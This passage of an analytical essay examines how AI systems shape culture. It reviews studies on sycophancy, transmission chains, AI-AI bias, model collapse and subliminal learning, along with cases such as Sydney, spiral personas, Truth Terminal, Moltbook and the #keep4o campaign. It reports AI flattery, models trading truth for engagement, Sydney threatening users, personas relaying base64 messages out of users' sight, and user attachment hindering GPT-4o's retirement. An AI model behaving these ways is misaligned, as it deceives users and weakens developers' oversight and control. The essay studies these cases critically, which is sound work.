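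The end of foot-binding is one example. From the late 19th century, Chinese reformers and foreign missionaries founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. As the political scientist Gerry Mackie has explained, this made it possible for families to give up a custom they could not easily abandon alone, because a girl with natural feet now had men she could marry. In some districts the nearly universal custom disappeared within about 30 years, after centuries in which selection between groups had not removed it.

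The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend this kind of change in *De-Moralization and the Evolution of Invalid Moral Norms*. They argue that giving up an unjustified moral rule is moral progress, other things being equal, because it corrects a mistake about morality and removes a needless limit on freedom. They also warn that people can still feel bound by a rule after the law and their neighbours have stopped enforcing it, so reform may take longer than it seems to.

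Hanson regards reformers as a main cause of cultural drift, whereas Kulveit and colleagues regard them as a protection. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) writes that changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason" but by cultural evolution. The end of foot-binding gives him some support, since many Chinese reformers opposed the practice partly because military defeats had made their country look backward. Reformers can also be badly wrong. Eugenics was a respectable cause among educated people in the early 20th century, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people because of it.

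But a reform can do good without pure motives, and reformers can correct a mistake in decades, while selection between groups would take centuries. Criticism and personal choice are probably people's main protection against harmful norms that are only a few decades old. The argument about AI could therefore hold even if selection between groups never had much effect, but it would have to rest on the danger that people will stop noticing harm, arguing about it and persuading each other to change.

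### What history can and cannot decide

History shows that people carrying a culture didn't guarantee that it was good for them or gave them what they wanted. It doesn't show how many deadly customs died out because they killed the people who carried them. Anthropologists could only visit societies that still existed, so groups that quickly destroyed themselves are probably missing from their records. This limit on deadly customs may have been stronger than the surviving customs suggest, or very few groups may ever have come close to it.

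It is also too early to judge Hanson's forecast. Proving that the norms of the past century are maladaptive would take a long decline of the societies that adopted them relative to groups that rejected them, and birth rates in most rich countries have been below replacement for only about fifty years.

Above all, no culture in history could have carried on without people. Anyone who thinks people have managed culture badly could reasonably hope that AI would do better. Whether AI would improve culture or make it worse depends on which ideas AI systems favour.

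## What AI systems favour when they write and select culture

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems would favour culture that they can easily understand or pass on, or that benefits them. Their main example, a chatbot persona that reappeared in other companies' models, is not enough to establish a general tendency. Experiments can now partly test this idea.

The results are relevant to three changes that people often confuse. If AI wrote most bedtime stories, the stories might become more alike. They might also shift in a consistent direction, such as becoming gentler, or in a way that benefits AI systems, such as always giving the child a robot as a best friend. The first change reduces the variation among stories and the second moves the average, and either can happen without the other.

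### Training on human approval

Developers commonly have people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. This rewards whatever people approve of, which includes being told they are right as well as getting correct answers.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma et al., 2023) analysed a large set of comparisons in which people chose between two AI answers. A match with the person's own views was one of the best predictors of which answer they chose. People sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

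In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Flattery from AI systems pushes different users in different directions. A flattering chatbot tells a vegan that eating meat is wrong and a butcher that it is natural. This could harden both their opinions without making them more alike or shifting the average view. So training AI systems to win users' approval can be bad for people without pushing culture in any particular direction.

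### The goals of whoever deploys the system

A company can also train or instruct an AI system to sell things or hold attention. In the experiment with sponsored books, an AI adviser roughly tripled the share of people who chose what the seller wanted.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small open models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the social media task, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. However, another language model played the audience, so the results may partly reflect what persuades language models rather than people.

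The experiment supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI will pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. It gives less support to the idea that AI has a direction of its own. The same model will write for a brewery or a temperance society, depending on who is paying, and both would get texts that appeal more strongly to readers. The brewery or the society would benefit directly, and AI systems would benefit only indirectly, if that success led people to use more of them.

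### What survives when models retell a text

Approval and profit are human pressures that act through AI. To find out whether models add tendencies of their own, researchers use a version of the telephone game that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932. One participant retells a story, the next retells that version, and so on. Comparing the versions shows what participants tend to keep, drop or add. Chains of people also converge, so convergence alone isn't peculiar to AI. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites experiments in which human chains drifted towards ways of naming colours that are common across cultures.

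Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had ChatGPT summarise stories three times in a row, using material from five earlier experiments with people. Like people, ChatGPT kept more of the details that were threatening, negative, about social relationships or in line with gender stereotypes. When a story left it unclear whether a man taking an old woman's bag was helping or robbing her, ChatGPT mostly interpreted the event negatively in its summaries. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think it picked up these habits from human writing, where such details are common because people like to pass them on. If so, ChatGPT was reinforcing human selection rather than replacing it.

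Longer chains produced more mixed results. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human texts through 50 steps with each of six models. The models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Rude and abusive language disappeared almost at once. Other properties changed in different directions depending on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. Texts also converged more strongly on tasks that gave the models more freedom, such as continuing a text.

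Perez and colleagues measured this convergence by fitting a straight line to the values of a property, such as length, at the two ends of a chain:

value at end = *I* + *s* × (value at start)

If *s* is 0, every chain ends at the same value. If *s* is 1, the differences between the original texts survive in full. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeated chains approach a fixed value of *I* / (1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor, with a strength of 1 − *s*.

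Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found a very strong attractor for how confident a text sounds. They wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners, from extremely cautious to absurdly certain, and passed each through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeating the process 100 times for each text. Nearly all the texts ended up sounding moderately confident, whether they started out cautious or assertive. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average gap between the five more cautious texts and the five more assertive ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which implies an *s* of about 0.08 and a strength of about 0.92.

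The same model also stripped out detail. Ghafouri and Ferrara started another set of chains with an invented news article about a plan to renovate three libraries. About nine of its 26 details survived. The city's name always survived, but quotations, percentages and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly vanished within a few steps. Much of this probably comes from each model's instruction to share "the important parts". A human editor cutting an article from 195 words to 50 would also drop most of the quotations. The study had no human chain for comparison.

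Their political experiment bears more directly on whether AI selection has a direction of its own. The texts gave arguments for and against proposals to allow apartment buildings in single-family neighbourhoods or to let a controversial speaker appear at a university. After 100 steps, the kinds of argument people find persuasive had kept 25% of their key content, while weaker arguments had kept 14%. Arguments for the proposals kept 19% and arguments against them 20%. In this case, AI selection favoured roughly what human selection would have, with almost no political tilt.

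The results on emotion differed between these experiments. In 2023, ChatGPT kept threats and bad news. In 2026, Gemini toned emotion down, and the two most emotional versions of a social media post dropped by more than three points on a seven-point scale. The stories and instructions also differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that what survives retelling depends on the model and the task, not simply on whether the reteller is an AI.

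### What models choose

AI systems also select culture when they recommend a product or shortlist a paper. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which Kulveit co-wrote, tested whether models favour things that AI has described. The study used human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-4, wrote their own descriptions of the same items. The same models then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders.

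The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

| Item | Models choosing | People choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People favoured GPT-4's product descriptions clearly less than the models did, which suggests that the models' preference wasn't simply due to better writing. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 13 research assistants supplied the human judgments, six for each type of item. For films described by GPT-3.5, there was no gap.

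In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) also defend the quality of the human descriptions. They say the product texts came from real shops, which often hire professionals to write them, and that academics put a lot of effort into their abstracts.

It matters whether each model prefers its own writing or AI writing in general, because competition between AI companies might keep several styles alive if each model preferred its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by reanalysing 21,828 choices from the experiment. After adjusting for how attractive each model's writing was and how much each chooser liked AI text, it found that models favoured their own writing by 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The design would almost certainly have detected a five-point preference, but it can't rule out a much smaller one.

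The models therefore seem to have similar preferences, so a seller could write one description that appeals to all of them. Żatuchin cites research that may explain why: models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. On this explanation, models would favour AI writing because it is familiar, without needing to recognise or care about other AI systems.

A tendency to choose by position complicates these results. In one set of choices, a model picked the first description 92% of the time. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this tendency pulls the score towards 50%, which hides a preference instead of creating one.

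### How AI output becomes AI input

A small bias could grow if AI output fed back into AI systems. The pizza glue mentioned earlier is a simple example of this loop. The journalist's article mocking the advice from Google's AI helped spread it, because the AI then used the article as a source and repeated the advice without the mockery.

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* attributes the AI's use of her article to training data. Live search is a more likely explanation, because the Google feature writes its answers from search results and was citing the article within weeks. The difference affects the fix, since a search company can stop using a bad source the same day, but a pattern learned in training may remain until somebody retrains the model. Google had already said it was limiting its use of jokes and user posts as sources, but this was a news article, which may be why it got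 through.

The slower loop, in which models are trained on the output of earlier models, can damage a model badly. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and co-authors trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare material disappears first because each model slightly underestimates how often it occurs.

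But real developers don't throw away their old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-authors showed in the same year how much this matters. In their simplest mathematical model, random errors in one generation add an amount *E* to the total error. If each generation's output replaces the data before it, the error after *n* generations is *n* × *E*. If developers add the new data to the old, it is at most

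*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds about 1.64 × *E*. After ten generations, the error is 10*E* in one case and about 1.55*E* in the other.

This is reassuring about random errors but less so about a consistent bias. Suppose that each model makes its text slightly more cheerful than its training data, by an amount *b*, and that every generation adds the same quantity of text to the pile. The excess cheerfulness of the *n*th model is then

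*b* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

This sum has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly, reaching about 2.9*b* after ten generations and 5.2*b* after a hundred. Keeping the human data would therefore greatly delay a consistent shift but not stop it. The calculation assumes that nobody notices and corrects the cheerfulness, and that people write nothing new.

Models may also pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. Alex Cloud and co-authors reported this in 2025 and called it "subliminal learning". They told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they trained a second model on the lists. When they asked the second model for its favourite animal, it often named the same one. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same or closely matched base models, which limits how far a trait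 could spread this way.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is also fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small adjustment to it, but disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. After training on numbers from a model that favoured wolves, the second model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers if the conversation opened with the same standard line as in training. Without that line, the figure was about 13%, compared with 9% before training.

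These tests used two small open models. Cloud and co-authors had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it retrains them. Even so, subliminal learning seems unlikely to spread values across a whole culture, and traits that are visible in the text can spread much more easily.

Developers can try to break the loop by keeping human text from before 2022, using detectors to remove AI text, or giving it less weight in training. Detectors miss some AI text, and about a quarter of web pages now contain some, so filtering can only reduce the problem. Filtering also wouldn't catch hidden traits, since the lists of numbers that carried them had already passed a strict filter. But Nief and colleagues cite a finding that the trait stops spreading if training skips the few places where the two models would have chosen different numbers.

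People can also interrupt the loop by publishing only the AI stories they like, so that human taste still affects what the next model learns. This protection weakens if AI systems also choose which stories to publish, because their shared taste for AI writing would then influence both the writing and the selection.

### Sameness, direction and advantage to AI

The best-supported claim is that AI systems favour sameness. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) gives the most vivid example. One model drew a picture from a sentence, another described the picture, and the first drew a new picture from that description, repeating the process for 100 rounds. One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through people reading in a library and ended in a luxurious red room. Across 700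 chains, the pictures settled into what Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music", stock scenes such as stormy lighthouses and gothic cathedrals.

The reported count of just 12 such motifs deserves little weight. The method sorts any collection into groups, and it produced more groups, not fewer, from smaller sets of the same results. A loop without people is also an extreme case, since few illustrators would redraw a picture 100 times from a machine's description without looking at the results.

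A 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser provides better evidence about ordinary use. They asked about 300 people to write a very short story and gave some of them access to story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the weakest writers gained most. But those stories were also more similar to each other. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though it left readers with less variety overall.

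There is some evidence that AI systems change texts in a consistent way, mainly in how they present an issue. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a text with three views on data privacy through 100 steps. The text initially explained what different people think, but by the end, on average fewer than one of the three views was still recognisable. Words that tell the reader what to do, such as "ensure" and "prioritize", nearly tripled as a share of the text. The models mostly turned a disagreement between people into a framework with headings. They hardly took sides, but this still changes how readers learn to think about an issue.

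It is less clear whether values shift as well. *Memetic Capture* argues that AI will favour the groups that dominate its training data and so marginalise other cultures. Perez and colleagues cite research in which a GPT model's answers resembled the values of Western, educated and rich societies, and other work in which models trained on human feedback leaned left on American politics. That is a plausible source of bias, but a model that expresses a view when asked does not necessarily impose it on a text it retells. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains showed almost no political tilt, which suggests as much, at least for one model and two issues.

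A shift that benefits AI systems has the weakest support, though AI systems' preference for AI-written descriptions is some evidence for it. Laurito and colleagues fear that this preference will create a "gate tax", where people have to pay for AI writing help to avoid being passed over. They also consider a more speculative future in which AI agents do business for themselves and gradually exclude people by choosing each other. With a gate tax, the money would go to AI companies, and people who used the tools would still be competing with each other.

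Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour AI as a subject. They asked 11 models for advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of five suggestions and usually came first. Because this may have been good advice, they also asked the models to estimate salaries. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10%, while official wage figures for closely matched jobs differed by less than 3%.

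The salary comparison is flawed because the official figures are prevailing wages, which reflect the going rate for an occupation in an area, not what a particular employer pays. If AI specialists earn more than others in the same occupation, part of what looks like bias is accurate. In another test, which avoids this problem, the models overestimated how many degrees and other qualifications AI programmes award by about 28% more than they did for similar computing programmes. All 11 models leaned the same way in both tests.

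This comes closest to evidence for Kulveit's worry that culture will persuade people to put resources into AI. But Trabelsi and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people who have read years of excited articles about AI may overestimate it as much as AI systems do. They also didn't test whether anyone followed the advice. General enthusiasm for AI in the training text would explain the results even if AI systems don't tend to favour themselves, though it could affect where students and money go in the same way.

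### Whether developers and users can change these tendencies

Developers can change much of this behaviour. Perez and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that it changed the kind of text that chains settled on. For example, the trained versions produced shorter but more difficult texts. Developers have also suppressed unwanted personas, and OpenAI undid the flattering update to GPT-4o after users complained. A developer could probably also train a model to keep hedges, or to judge human and AI descriptions evenly.

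It is harder to notice what needs correcting. Developers usually test single answers, but a small bias may become visible only after many steps. In one of Perez and colleagues' tests, Mistral's model produced less abusive text than Meta's small Llama 3 model at the first step, but more abusive text after nine steps. Companies also have more reason to look for some biases than others. A shop will want to know if its AI recommends worse products because of how somebody described them, but hardly anyone loses money when a summary leaves out who disagreed with whom.

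Users can switch models, which gives companies a reason to suit different tastes. This should work reasonably well for faults that users notice and dislike, but it works badly for flattery, which users often like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users missed its warmth that the company quickly restored it for paying customers. Switching also helps less if the available models share a bias, and they all seem to favour AI writing. The person affected often doesn't choose the model, either. If a publisher uses AI to screen manuscripts, a novelist can't ask for a different model and may never learn that one read the book.

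## AI-made personas, memes and religions that spread through people

Most of the experiments on what AI systems favour left people out. In everyday life, a chatbot's words usually spread only if somebody posts them, pays for them or pastes them into another chatbot. Several chatbot characters and two invented religions have spread this way since 2023. They are the closest thing so far to culture that starts in AI and depends on people to spread it, although it is often unclear how much of it started in AI.

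### Sydney

Kulveit and colleagues' main example is Sydney. Sydney is an *AI persona*, a recognisable character that a language model takes on and that can reappear in other conversations or models. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing and instructed it to keep its code name, Sydney, secret. The chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. Within weeks, Microsoft changed the system so that nobody could call up the character.

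By then, users had posted their conversations because they were funny or frightening, and journalists and bloggers had written about them. They wrote enough to get Sydney into the training data of later models. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, a 2024 essay on Gwern Branwen's website, argues that this made Sydney "immortal", because a future model can pick up the character from its training or from a web search. The essay mentions reports of Sydney-like outbursts from Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft Copilot. The most striking came from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. These are anecdotes, and some of the users were probably trying to bring Sydney back.

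Milička and Bednářová (2026) made a more systematic collection in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*. They asked 12 models for children's stories about pairs of animals, most with a hidden message about a subject such as how humans and AI live together. The models made 4,536 attempts in all, with either no instructions, Bing's original instructions, or only the sentence "You are Sydney". Given Bing's instructions, Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half the requests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet replied that it was Claude, not Sydney, and wrote the story anyway.

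When told only that it was Sydney, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote short parallel sentences, such as "I'm confused. I'm afraid. I made a mistake." The original Sydney did this too, probably because of a technical fault that newer models don't have. Claude may therefore have learned the habit from old transcripts, but this is a single example, and chatbots often write like that without any mention of Sydney. Milička and Bednářová published the stories for others to analyse and did not measure how closely the new Sydneys resembled the old one.

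Sydney is good evidence that a persona can outlast the product it came from because people wrote about it. Sherlock Holmes has also lasted because people wrote about him, and any of these models will also play him on request. The 2024 essay predicted that finished assistants would rarely turn into Sydney in normal use, and that sceptics could always blame the user's prompt when one did.

### Spiral personas

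Some later personas got far more help from their users. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes chatbot characters that wrote endlessly about spirals, recursion and their own awakening, and whose users filled Reddit with their messages. Lopez sets out the following stages, while warning that the order and timing varied a lot:

- April 2025: Users, nearly all of them talking to GPT-4o, report that they have "awakened" their AI.
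- May: The user and the persona introduce themselves on Reddit as a "dyad", often with a long manifesto by the persona. The user's earlier interests fade from the account.
- June: The pair start a project. Many publish "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", files meant to restore one particular persona. Others set up forums or campaign for AI rights.
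- July: AI writes almost all of the account's comments, and personas hold long conversations with each other.
- August: Activity cools after OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, and many users grieve for it.

Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. That makes OpenAI's 27 March update to GPT-4o a more likely cause than the more notorious update about a month later, which made the model flatter users. On 10 April ChatGPT also began remembering past chats, and users said that this helped. The people involved ranged from grandmothers to successful software developers. Lopez thinks the strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism.

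These findings come from one person reading hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand. Lopez doesn't say how many accounts fitted the pattern or compare them with other heavy users of ChatGPT. The findings also leave out anyone who had such a persona but never posted about it. The dates are probably reliable because posts are dated, but the predictors are little more than impressions.

In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, while their users presumably kept relaying the messages without reading them. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, commitments to preserve life and avoid violence. Of these cases, this one comes closest to AI systems hosting each other's ideas. But the users could have stopped at any time, and anyone can decode base64 in seconds.

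Some people in dyads would dispute this description of their behaviour. *Dialectic or Spiral?* (2025), a reply to Lopez, defends dyads as deliberate, creative collaboration, though it lists dependency and "identity creep" among their risks. The movement had shrunk by September 2025 but not ended, as Lopez was still finding new cases after GPT-4o's withdrawal.

### Two invented religions

The artist Andy Ayrey ran a project in which chatbots talked to each other. Two copies of Claude 3 invented a religion based on Goatse, an obscene shock image from the early web. According to Know Your Meme, another of Ayrey's bots, Truth Terminal, became fixated on it after joining them. Truth Terminal started posting on X in June 2024. Helm reported in The Information that it had a few dozen followers until the investor Marc Andreessen began joking with it and gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

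In October 2024, an anonymous account sent the bot a link to a new cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. The bot promoted it, and within days GOAT had a market value of $150 million. The Daily Dot reported that month that the bot had 63,400 followers and a wallet worth nearly half a million dollars, funded by traders' donations. Traders had a reason to spread the religion whether or not they believed it, because attention raised the price of their coins.

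Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that the AI wrote the posts but Ayrey approved them before they went out. Blockworks also suspects that Ayrey nudged the bot towards Andreessen. In BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), Ayrey says that Andreessen privately checked that the bot was autonomous before paying. Andreessen did not comment. The software group Nous Research points out that a bot can't prove its autonomy while a person handles its posts. The religion came from AI, but Ayrey chose which parts of it the public saw. By October 2025 the bot's supporters were seeking legal rights for it, the kind of recognition that Harari warned about at Davos.

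The other religion appeared on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. According to ForkLog, an owner announced on X within two days that his agent had founded a faith called Crustafarianism while he slept, and that the faith had 43 prophets when he woke. It had five tenets and a scripture, "The Book of Molt", according to Fortune (2026). Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them. They also found that the site's database was open, so anyone could post as any agent.

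Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by timing it. The software woke each agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at a steady rhythm. For each account, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li scored accounts by how irregularly they posted. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one that posts three times in ten minutes and then again a day later scores well above 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 accounts with enough posts to score, 26.5% looked autonomous, 36.8% looked human-prompted and the rest fell in between. The account that founded Crustafarianism scored above 2. None of the six themes that made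 Moltbook famous, which included claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, started with an account that looked autonomous.

Li's main conclusion is probably right, but the method is less precise than its figures make it seem. A 44-hour shutdown in early February left a long gap in the record of any agent that posted both before and after it, which makes even a steady agent look irregular. Irregular timing also doesn't show what the owner asked for, since "Start a lobster religion" and "go and post something interesting" would produce the same posting pattern. Li also takes the founding post's absurd humour, with its "63 Prophet seats", as a sign of a human author, but Ayrey's chatbots had already written absurd scripture.

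Li also reports that human influence on a thread halves with every 0.65 levels of replies, so that AI soon takes over the conversation. But that figure comes largely from the length of the messages, and replies are shorter than posts whoever started the thread. Messages shrank from 108 words to 19 in threads apparently started by a person, and from 113 to 22 in threads apparently started by an autonomous agent.

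The agents showed little sign of forming a community that passed on a faith. On average, 91% of the material on the six themes was new top-level posts rather than replies, and agents returned each other's comments only about 1% of the time. After the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents, the share of posts with anti-human content fell by two thirds. People spread Crustafarianism mostly by sharing screenshots as a joke, a marvel or a warning, and none of these sources describes a human convert.

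### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest and best-documented case involves GPT-4o, a model that many users simply liked. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o and got OpenAI to bring it back.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user had named the persona Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Demands for rights appeared in 52% of posts that spoke of something "forced" on users, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language, but the first group contained only 31 posts.

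As the campaign to keep GPT-4o grew, Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two headings. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts, so the exact shares are less certain than the overall mix.

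Posting peaked in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good and this time did not reverse its decision. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though only paying customers could choose it. Because the service had hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some business customers kept access until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page. Wu found that the protest faded slowly after the retirement but had not stopped by the end of March.

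The campaign kept the model available for about six more months, and may have affected its successors for longer. OpenAI says that the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and include settings for warmth. If users' attachment works as a form of selection, it preserved some of GPT-4o's manner but not the model.

### Spreading without intending to

On the parasite reading, a persona can spread without scheming. Suppose that thousands of users each end up with a slightly different persona. One says goodbye politely when the conversation ends, while another says it dreads being forgotten and gives its user a prompt that will bring it back. A month later there will be more copies of the second, even if neither had any plan or feeling. Similarly, users keep a persona they love going with posts, money and petitions, while one that bores them disappears.

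*Persona Parasitology*, an essay by Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the pattern of text spreads, rather than the persona, which is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while belonging to a pattern that harms people, so its kindness isn't evidence that the pattern is safe. Douglas also expects the amount of harm to depend on how the pattern spreads. A persona sustained by one long private relationship depends on a user who keeps functioning. One that spreads through public posts depends on its user only until the posts are up, and text that gets into training data no longer depends on the user.

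How far seeds can spread a persona is partly a matter of arithmetic. If *n* people try each published seed, it works for a share *p* of them, and a share *q* of those people publish a seed of their own, then each seed leads on average to

*R* = *n* × *p* × *q*

new ones. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. If 20 people tried each seed, more than one in ten of those for whom it worked would have to publish another for the numbers to grow. If *R* is below 1, seeds only multiply what the model starts by itself. Every unprompted case then produces 1 / (1 − *R*) cases in total, or two if *R* is 0.5, and the movement dwindles once the model stops producing new ones.

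The cooling that Lopez saw in August 2025 fits an *R* below 1, but it is weak evidence because GPT-4o was soon back for paying customers and Lopez was writing only a month later.

The GPT-4o campaign is the most worrying case on this reading, because users' attachment to the model interfered with a company's control over its own product. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards this as a safety problem, since a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that companies may keep such models running longer than makes technical sense. Lopez suggests that future models will know the tactic works. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o told users to campaign for it, though users may have written an unknown number of the posts with its help.

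### Steering, mirroring and ordinary enthusiasm

A more sceptical view is that people directed the AIs' behaviour. This explains much of Truth Terminal and Moltbook, where owners could choose their bots' posts and personalities. Michigan Public (2026) notes that the makers of Moltbook agents could prompt them to act calmly or aggressively. Many spiral users also got the awakening they had asked for, since they began with a seed prompt that promised one.

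Another possibility is that the model mirrors its user. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes how an agent whose owner had it schedule Islamic prayers answered another agent's post from an Islamic perspective. Lopez found a few personas that opposed spiralism and seemed to be copying their users' opinions. But mirroring doesn't easily explain why so many different people ended up with spirals.

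The similarities between users' posts may come from the model itself. Lopez notes that many users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and thought they had been stolen. Lopez takes the repetition as a clue to what the AI wants, but it could equally mean that one model gave thousands of people the same answer. Milička and Bednářová noticed that older models tend to call every small animal in their stories "Pip", a name that can recur without people passing it on to each other. A commenter on Douglas's essay adds that training data contain plenty of vaguely spiritual writing and that some users find it very engaging, so a model trained to hold attention could easily produce it.

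A commenter on Lopez's essay objected that describing the personas as parasites leaves out what the users believe. People who think a sentient being is in trouble will naturally post strange texts on its behalf, out of misguided altruism. The commenter compared the parasite description to calling Christianity a text that infects people and makes them build large halls to read it aloud in, which omits that Christians think it is true. Another commenter replied that this would be an illuminating description of religion, and that the personas that spread best will claim to be sentient whether or not they are.

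Lopez answered that people who host a persona willingly are still hosts, and that many users were moved by a sense of their own importance as well as by kindness. But the objection reveals a weakness in Lopez's case for harm, which depends on the personas feeding false beliefs that Lopez barely describes in the essay. Lopez explained that some cases were borderline and that details could have drawn hostility towards the people concerned. Leaving out the details was considerate, but it prevents others from checking the claim.

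The GPT-4o campaign also resembles ordinary fandom. In 1968, *Star Trek* viewers sent the broadcaster NBC so many letters that it kept the series for a third season, though it cancelled the show a year later. Viewers' affection for the series kept it on the air, so the parasite reading fits *Star Trek* just as well. In its broadest form, the reading would count anything popular as a parasite. To be more than a description, it needs evidence that the AI's output changed what people did and that the change harmed them.

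### Telling these explanations apart

Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests setting aside whether an AI means what it writes and asking about causes and effects in the outside world. When a persona appears in many places, the main causes to distinguish are people copying a text, a model repeatedly producing the same thing, and users supplying the ideas.

| What one could check | If people copy a text | If one model keeps producing it | If users supply it |
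|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when the model is withdrawn | The persona carries on in other models | New cases mostly stop | Users recreate it wherever they go |
| What sceptical users get from the same model | Nothing unusual unless they paste in a seed | The same themes as everyone else | Sceptical personas |
| Whether texts share accidental details, such as a misspelling | Often, and one can trace them back | Rarely, though the themes match | Only within one user's writing |

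Scholars of medieval manuscripts use shared mistakes in this way to work out who copied from whom. The same method could show how many of the seeds on Reddit descend from earlier ones. It would need a large, dated collection of posts and, ideally, the private chats behind them. OpenAI has those chats, but outside researchers mostly don't.

These explanations can also combine. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drifted from the roles their owners gave them towards behaviour common in their training data, and shifted their posts towards whatever earned upvotes. The owners' initial roles, the training data and the forum's votes all influenced what these agents posted.

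Douglas made predictions that could test the parasite reading. If that reading is right, different strains should have appeared by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid public spread. Habits that help a persona survive, such as asking for continuity, should have lasted, while decoration such as the spirals should have changed. Douglas would take it as evidence against strong selection if the personas still look much alike. Lopez's essay doesn't count personas by type, so there is no firm baseline for 2025.

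It may be easier to test the prediction that personas that get people to post a great deal harm their users more than personas that stay in private conversations. Researchers could follow users of both kinds for a year and record their sleep, spending, work and friendships. They would have to recruit people before the posting began, because people who are already distressed may post more. They would also need a third group of people who use chatbots heavily but have no persona.

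## Deference to AI judgment as a social norm

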